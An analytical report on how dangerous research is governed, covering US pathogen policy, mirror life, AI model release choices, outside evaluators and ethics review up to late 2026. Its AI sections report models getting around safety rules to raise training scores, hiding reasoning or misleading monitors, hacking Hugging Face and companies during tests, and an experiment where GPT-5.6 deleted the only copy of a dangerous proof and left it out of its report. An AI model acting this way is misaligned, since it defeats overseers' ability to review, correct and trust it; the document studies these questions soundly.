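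Little of this oversight system was visibly operating by late 2026. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' detailed instructions by 17 November. The list of policy changes for researchers in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, with entries up to 16 November, still included a notice for institutions to watch for the instructions. The projects paused in 2025 remain paused until the instructions are issued, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension is therefore the main measure the government has enforced so far.

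In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, with a biosafety policy for all biohazards. The new policy would lighten the rules for low-risk work and strengthen the local committees. The comment period closed in October.

### What virologists say, and the replies

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports oversight but argues that the new policy would shut down work the country needs to deal with outbreaks. It also finds the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous, and the policy's wording supports that criticism. Research is dangerous if it carries a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, and potentially dangerous if experts would expect such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists must decide which phrase fits before doing the experiment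 and could lose five years of funding over that decision, so a cautious university will probably avoid both kinds of research.

Some people who wanted stricter rules also worry about the wording. In Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who had applauded the 2024 policy, thinks the new one is meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, takes the opposite view. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies" into one clear standard and does not forbid the development of essential medical products.

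The argument about wording rests on an older one about how dangerous the research is. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the accident record of high-containment laboratories to estimate the risk. They put the chance of a worker becoming infected at about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, and the chance of such an infection starting a wide outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. Since a pandemic could kill many millions, they expected an average of at least 2,000 deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

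Fouchier replied that his laboratory had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He factored in each precaution and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But an estimate like his depends on the precautions failing independently, and the CDC's accidents in 2014 suggest that a single lapse in management can make several fail at once. The higher estimate is the safer basis for policy, even if it is probably too high for the best laboratories.

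Virologists also say that these experiments reveal which changes in a wild virus to watch for, and so help officials choose vaccines before an outbreak. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports experts' warnings that limiting carefully regulated research could weaken preparedness. Critics answer that safer methods can supply much of the same knowledge, and that surveillance has rarely been quick enough to use the rest. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on better facilities and training than take "the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His position follows the Asilomar approach of containing risky research instead of prohibiting it, which is a good approach for most pathogens but is weakest for the few experiments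 where one escape could be irreversible.

### A warning before the technology exists

Mirror bacteria would be in that last group. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and viruses recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

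In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create these organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should make clear they would not support attempts to do so. Some of the signatories had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

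Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away. The scientists therefore spoke up far earlier than Fouchier's critics could, and earlier than Berg's group, whose members already had the enzymes they needed. Nobody has a finished paper to withhold or loses credit for a discovery by holding back. The drawback of speaking up so early is that the case for danger rests on inference from what biologists know about immunity and ecology. The most direct test would require the organism that the scientists want nobody to make.

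CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world took up the subject after the warning, and it was among the topics discussed at Asilomar two months later. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the signatories, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. The US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes ineligible for funding. It came 19 months after the warning, compared with about a decade between the mousepox paper and the first American policy on dual-use research.

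It is a funding rule, however, and no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to Huxiu. Scientists are also divided over whether a ban now would be premature. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes some pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that prevention is proving harder than the agreement suggests, because researchers have to decide where restrictions should begin. Some parts a mirror cell would need could also help chemists make mirror-image drugs. If restrictions cover only the finished organism, laboratories may assemble nearly everything required before any rule applies, but restrictions that begin much earlier will stop useful chemistry that endangers nobody.

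## What AI researchers publish, release and withhold, 2018–2026

Like the scientists who warned about mirror life, AI researchers began to argue about dangerous results before anyone had done much harm with them. In February 2018, 26 people from universities, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse the technology. They wanted AI researchers to learn from fields with more experience of dual-use work. They wrote that biotechnologists and computer security researchers normally consider how a capability could be misused before deciding how much to publish, and that AI developers could try the same. The borrowing is documented, but the report made biology sound more cautious than it was, since journals had printed both bird-flu papers in full.

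Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, similarly proposed transferring practices from computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics to machine learning. He assumed that some people will always try to misuse whatever is technically possible, so he asked how much skill and money they would need, which depends on what researchers share. He ranked eight degrees of availability, from an idea, through a detailed paper, training data and a trained model, up to a ready-made product anyone can use. A researcher can stop at any of these, whereas Szilard and Joliot had argued over whether to publish a measurement.

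### The staged release of GPT-2

The first prominent test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2. This language model could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

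OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the older name for coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Three of the six people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had worked on the 2018 report and brought the idea with them.

The company then released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

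| Date in 2019 | Largest model released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and some sample texts |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger models to partners studying misuse and defences |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released tools for detecting GPT-2's writing |

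Some academics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that outsiders could not check its claims. Other critics used arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat. The team published Grover's code, but for several months gave the largest model only to researchers who asked by email. One member told Shevlane and Dafoe that attackers could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to know how it worked.

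Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish. He favored publication for opposite reasons, which suggests that his position owed much to the habit of openness.

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 to try to show that withholding the model was futile. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Gokaslan also pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking much longer. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also tried to copy the model, decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI.

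By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Readers in a study by its partners at Cornell University gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The company acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

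The nine-month delay in GPT-2's full release worked reasonably well as a rehearsal, but its effect on harm is almost impossible to judge. The misuse might never have come, and two students had already shown that the model could not be kept secret. In computer security, a delay gives the software's maker time to write a patch. The GPT-2 delay lacked that purpose because nobody could fix the public's willingness to believe what it reads.

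### Harms that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe centred their 2020 argument on that difference. They held that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed concepts, and often conclusions, from computer security without checking whether AI resembled software in the ways that mattered.

Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". What a laboratory releases determines who falls into this zone. A new insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

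Publication helps defenders more if they did not already know about the danger and if it brings more people to work on the problem, but they still need a remedy that can reach everyone at risk. In some fields, publication barely helps them. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not have helped anyone in the 1960s build a better bunker.

Publishing the details of a flaw in a widely used mail program is easy to justify once the maker has released a fix. The details are then of little use to an attacker, and other programmers can learn from the mistake.

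Software that can imitate a person's voice is a much harder case. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer said criminals had used AI to copy the boss's voice. Few fraudsters could invent such software, but many could run it, which puts them in the Goldilocks zone. They exploit people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be removed by a software update. Companies can tell their staff to call back on a known number before paying, but each company has to do so separately and staff have to remember.

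Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that automatically detecting fake voices would work as a patch. A telephone company would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about real callers. Attackers can also train their software against the detector. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the most recognisable fake articles, the rest were harder to catch unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

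Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They left out other benefits of openness, such as faster science, so their conclusion supports assessing the risks before publishing, but not general secrecy.

They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They said a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This is sensible advice for people writing norms, but it does not solve the problem Szilard could not solve. A laboratory that follows the better rule alone loses the credit, and the public may be no safer. This problem matters more when more people can do the same work, as two students could in 2019.

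In 2019, most AI researchers seem to have been open to some kind of check before publication. That autumn, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, their 2021 paper, reported that a clear majority wanted research institutions to assess potential harms before publication. About one in six of those invited replied, and they may have been the ones most interested in ethics. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered people who published papers, while the important decisions were moving to a few companies that sold access to models.

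### From withholding papers to controlling access

OpenAI never released the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let customers send text to it over the internet. This allowed the company to watch for misuse and cut off users, which it could not do with downloaded copies, and also to charge for access.

In February 2023, Meta compromised between releasing and withholding its LLaMA model by giving the weights only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Sharing the bird-flu methods only with approved readers, as some members of the biosecurity board wanted, would have carried the same risk of a leak.

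In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, its training data and how the company had built it, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In 2019 the company had cited only safety concerns. That year, Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories would use safety as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Because the 2023 report gave both reasons together, readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

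By 2026, companies with similar models were making different choices about access. Anthropic at first restricted its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks, or slightly less so. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

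Anthropic later combined the two approaches. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction helps explain where such an arrangement should work best. A security team with Mythos can find and repair flaws in its own software, so early access gives defenders an advantage, much as advance notice does in coordinated disclosure. Biology offers no equivalent repair. The time gained by restricting the design of pathogens helps only if someone uses it to build defences such as vaccines, and the restriction may have to last indefinitely. In both fields, the restriction also loses its value once a rival releases an equally capable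 model without safeguards. According to Transformer, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was only three to six months behind the leaders.

By the summer, the US government was also involved in release decisions. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch and, at their request, first released it to a small group of trusted partners whose names it shared with the government. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that this preview gave time to assess the model's capabilities, and that it followed an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first leading American model to be cleared through a government access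 process.

GPT-5.6 was released in stages, as GPT-2 had been, but OpenAI had chosen the stages for GPT-2 itself. Control over fission papers had also passed from scientists to the government, but officials then kept most of that work secret for years, while GPT-5.6 was public within weeks.

### Models that stay inside

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that staged release can continue. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told the news site Axios about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

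The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had learned to get around safety rules when that raised their scores in training. Others hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. The sources were anonymous and did not agree on a remedy, so the article is evidence of serious disagreement rather than of a common demand by staff.

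Their fear differs from OpenAI's in 2019, when the company worried about what other people would do with GPT-2 and could address that by withholding the model. If a model itself may act against its operators' wishes, withholding it protects nobody, just as hiding a paper would not have kept a virus inside Berg's laboratory. Mills notes that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

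Another objection to internal-only models is that outsiders cannot examine them. When a company releases a model, academics, journalists and millions of users soon discover faults that its own testers missed. If it never releases the model, only its staff and the people it chooses to admit, such as embedded evaluators, can examine it. Shevlane and Dafoe listed this among the disadvantages of secrecy in 2020, since people need to know what laboratories are working on to hold them to account. The company would also keep the benefits of its best model, including any help the model gave in building the next one.

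Even for released models, outside testing can depend on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. If a company can refuse testing before a public launch, the institute is in an even weaker position when the company doesn't plan to release the model.

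### Evidence held back from an evaluation

Anthropic gave considerable access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase in pace.

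Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

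Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had read the private version agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without the evidence missing from the public version, readers have to take both judgements largely on trust.

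On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused in its reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), repeating that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish operations, accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

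Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Speeding up rivals can be dangerous, because if every company learns how to accelerate its research, all of them will have less time to make their models safe. A company would also want to avoid helping rivals in order to protect its profits, and Anthropic's letter gives both reasons. Byrne's second request, for a confidential copy for a committee, partly separates the two. Rivals would learn nothing from that copy unless someone leaked it, so the safety argument for refusing it is much weaker than the safety argument against publication. Breit's committee faced a similar choice in 1940 and circulated restricted papers to a small group of readers.

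### Cryptography, November and December 2026

Companies can also publish a model's discoveries without releasing the model. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Such a proof doesn't directly endanger anyone, but results about codes might, and Anthropic had some to publish at the end of November.

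Most encryption in use today relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments are replacing it with post-quantum methods. Many of these rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. The main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra structure that keeps the keys short. Cryptographers had long wondered whether this structure might also help an attacker.

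On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice codes. The news site The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a computer program had checked the proofs.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1024 steps, and a method that grows with the cube of the size might take 2^30, or about a billion. A typical quasi-polynomial formula, the size raised to the power of its base-2 logarithm, gives 2^100 steps, which is far fewer than the exponential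 method but still more than any computer could take. These figures are only illustrative, and the number of steps in a real attack depends on its details.

Outside experts therefore had to work out what the result meant in practice. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, also in November, so its members must have seen the work in advance or reacted within hours. They found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but they expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum codes. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

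This went more smoothly than the disputes of the 1970s, when cryptographers could not know which of their results worried the NSA. Publication let the people responsible for the codes look for weaknesses before attackers had a practical method. Anthropic also gave up little by being open, because anyone can check a proof without seeing the model that found it. METR's evidence can't be checked this way, because verifying a claim about a company's internal research requires seeing the research.

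Officials were less open about another set of discoveries, which concern the cryptography now in use and remain unpublished. In the same week, these discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to new codes, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

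There is a good case for withholding the details of a new way to break encryption. Banks, telephone makers and governments need years to replace their encryption, so publishing after the 90 days that usually suffice for a software flaw would leave most of them exposed. New encryption also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. But if researchers issue a warning without details, people have to spend a great deal of money on a claim they can't check. Attackers can also infer from the warning that there is something to find, as Soviet physicists did from the missing fission papers.

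### When an AI agent decides what to report

People made all of these decisions, but AI agents now carry out research with little supervision. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that when agents both run and review the work, nobody asks whether to release a result unless someone has added that step. The paper recommends neither having a person check every result, which is no longer possible, nor giving up control.

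Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what AI agents do when they decide what to disclose. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. In the scenario, the model had to send its organisation a progress report and could send no other message, and such reports often leaked to the military.

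Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. The experimenters tried eight main findings in each subject, five of them dual-use, and kept the additional ones the same. One main finding was a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompts included no warning that a finding was dangerous, so the model had to identify the danger unaided.

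GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the trials, it deleted the result and did not report it. In one factoring trial, it destroyed the only copy of the proof, read the routine files and described only the ordinary findings. Three newer models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always reported it when they did.

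The scenario was invented, and the remark about leaks to the military gave the agent an obvious reason to suppress the proof, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real laboratory. They do show that models available in the same year can behave very differently in the same situation. The experimenters compare the agent's choice to Szilard's secret patent of the 1930s. But Szilard gave his patent to the Admiralty, where officials could read it and he could later ask for it back. An agent that deletes the only copy of a proof and omits it from the report prevents its organisation from reviewing the decision.

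## Ethics review and outside evaluation of AI research, 2014–2026

Human researchers can also avoid review, often without breaking any rule. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from friends and others saw fewer gloomy ones, and a program counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote very slightly gloomier ones. A Facebook data scientist and two academics published the results in June 2014, and many people were angry that the company had experimented on its users' moods without asking them.

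US rules on human subjects did not bind Facebook, a private company spending its own money. The review board at Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell professor had seen only the results. The journal later published a note of concern about consent, but accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules.

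If a university had run the same experiment on a federal grant, the users would have counted as human subjects. Data collected from the web can escape ethics review no matter who funds the work. In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, to help others train face-recognition programs. They gathered the pictures from the web without asking the people in them, who included journalists and critics of surveillance. Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019, but copies continued to circulate.

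Review boards consider only the risks to research subjects, so they don't consider the risk to someone whom the police later misidentify with a face-recognition program. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that most AI research at Stanford, their own university, goes ahead without review by such a board.

### Conferences ask about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to add a statement about the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Research funders already asked for something similar. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". But Carina Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.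 NeurIPS did ask about harm, but authors may have had reason to understate it because they wanted their papers accepted.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce the harm, but the statements varied in how specific and certain they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) and compared them by subject, location and type of employer. They concluded that a requirement to write such statements needs clear guidance and a reason for authors to take it seriously.

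NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, after one year. Possible harm to society was one of many questions on the checklist, alongside others about data, consent and whether others could repeat the results. The conference also issued ethics guidelines that year. Of more than 9,000 submissions, it accepted several only on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

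A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but the researchers have usually finished the work by then and can send it elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to such papers at ICLR, another leading conference, which makes its reviews public. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for ethics. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version.

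In 217 of those later versions, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details, obtaining consent or adding safety tests. The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

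The 17 per cent is a rough measure of the flags' influence. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag left nothing to trace, and some of the 76 may have changed their methods for other reasons. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so some flags were probably mistaken. Still, these numbers give little sign that conferences steer research. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review plans before the experiments begin.

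### Stanford makes money depend on review

Bernstein's group had already set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford in 2020 to review research plans early. It tied the review to grants because it saw funding as "a rare moment of institutional leverage" over researchers who otherwise needed no approval.

Applicants to a Stanford institute that funds AI research had to describe the main risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The institute judged the proposals on merit as usual, then sent those it wanted to fund to a panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. The panel could raise further risks, suggest collaborators and exchange comments with the researchers. The institute released the money only after the researchers had completed the process.

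Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a program meant to help students stay in education. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. Its researchers could respond by bringing in someone who studies marginalised students and testing whether the program works equally well for different groups.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large proposals and on 29 per cent of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, misuse, and people missing from the data. When the group surveyed the researchers afterwards, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

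The survey suggests that researchers can find such a review useful and tolerable, but it does not measure whether any project did less harm. The panel could not refuse a grant, since the institute made the final decision.

This approach has a documented origin in human-subjects review. The group cites the Belmont Report, notes that institutional review boards arose from a condition on public funding, and uses the same kind of condition to cover risks that those boards ignore. But this condition works only on researchers who need the grant, and the companies that build the largest AI models pay for their own research.

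### Boards that companies could ignore

Some companies set up their own ethics boards. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

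Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for longer. In 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put face recognition in its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

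A company's managers can stop research much more easily. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. Google said the paper had overlooked relevant research. Gebru left the company in the dispute that followed. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. The case gives little reason to expect an employer to stop research when doing so would hurt its own interests.

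### Evaluators move into the laboratories

The leading AI companies turned to outside testers instead. Until recently, a tester often received a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, describes the problems with this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

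Incidents in 2026 showed that the first two problems were real. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it used on public versions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI as saying that companies' published evaluations may not represent how the companies themselves use the models.

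In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work at the company with the kind of access an employee has. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. That autumn, companies signed a White House accord on AI that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

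On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports from outside, now had employee-like access. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, describe the terms in more detail. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The most detailed conditions are for Apollo Research, which is to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

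| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What they may publish | Their assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto | Two reports on methods, conclusions and questions they could not answer |
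| What the company may remove | Material in set categories, such as customer data and model designs; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What they may say about the removals | Whether they consider them justified | How they affect the conclusions |
| Power to stop training or a release | None announced | None announced |

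OpenAI added a rule that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects against errors and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that an evaluator can get only by being on site.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less access than an employee has. Another organisation, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, but that run is the company's largest of its kind, and METR sets its own priorities within the assessment.

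### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic Opens Employee-Like Access to an Outside AI Monitor* (2026). Companies do give METR free use of their models.

Anthropic has different terms with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic is paying the firm to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluators will still be evaluating a paying customer.

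Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the goodwill of the company it evaluates. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

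METR acknowledged this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that it relies on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It offered companies a silent exit from the exercise, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But an evaluator that companies could not turn away would have had less need to protect those relationships.

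Companies welcome some kinds of outside testing. OpenAI had already worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring before the November agreements, and it has preliminarily agreed to another, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. But OpenAI has good reason to want its monitoring to work. It would be harder for the company to accept a finding that it should delay a profitable release, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment show how much of the evidence for such a finding might stay private.

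### Whether anyone can refuse approval

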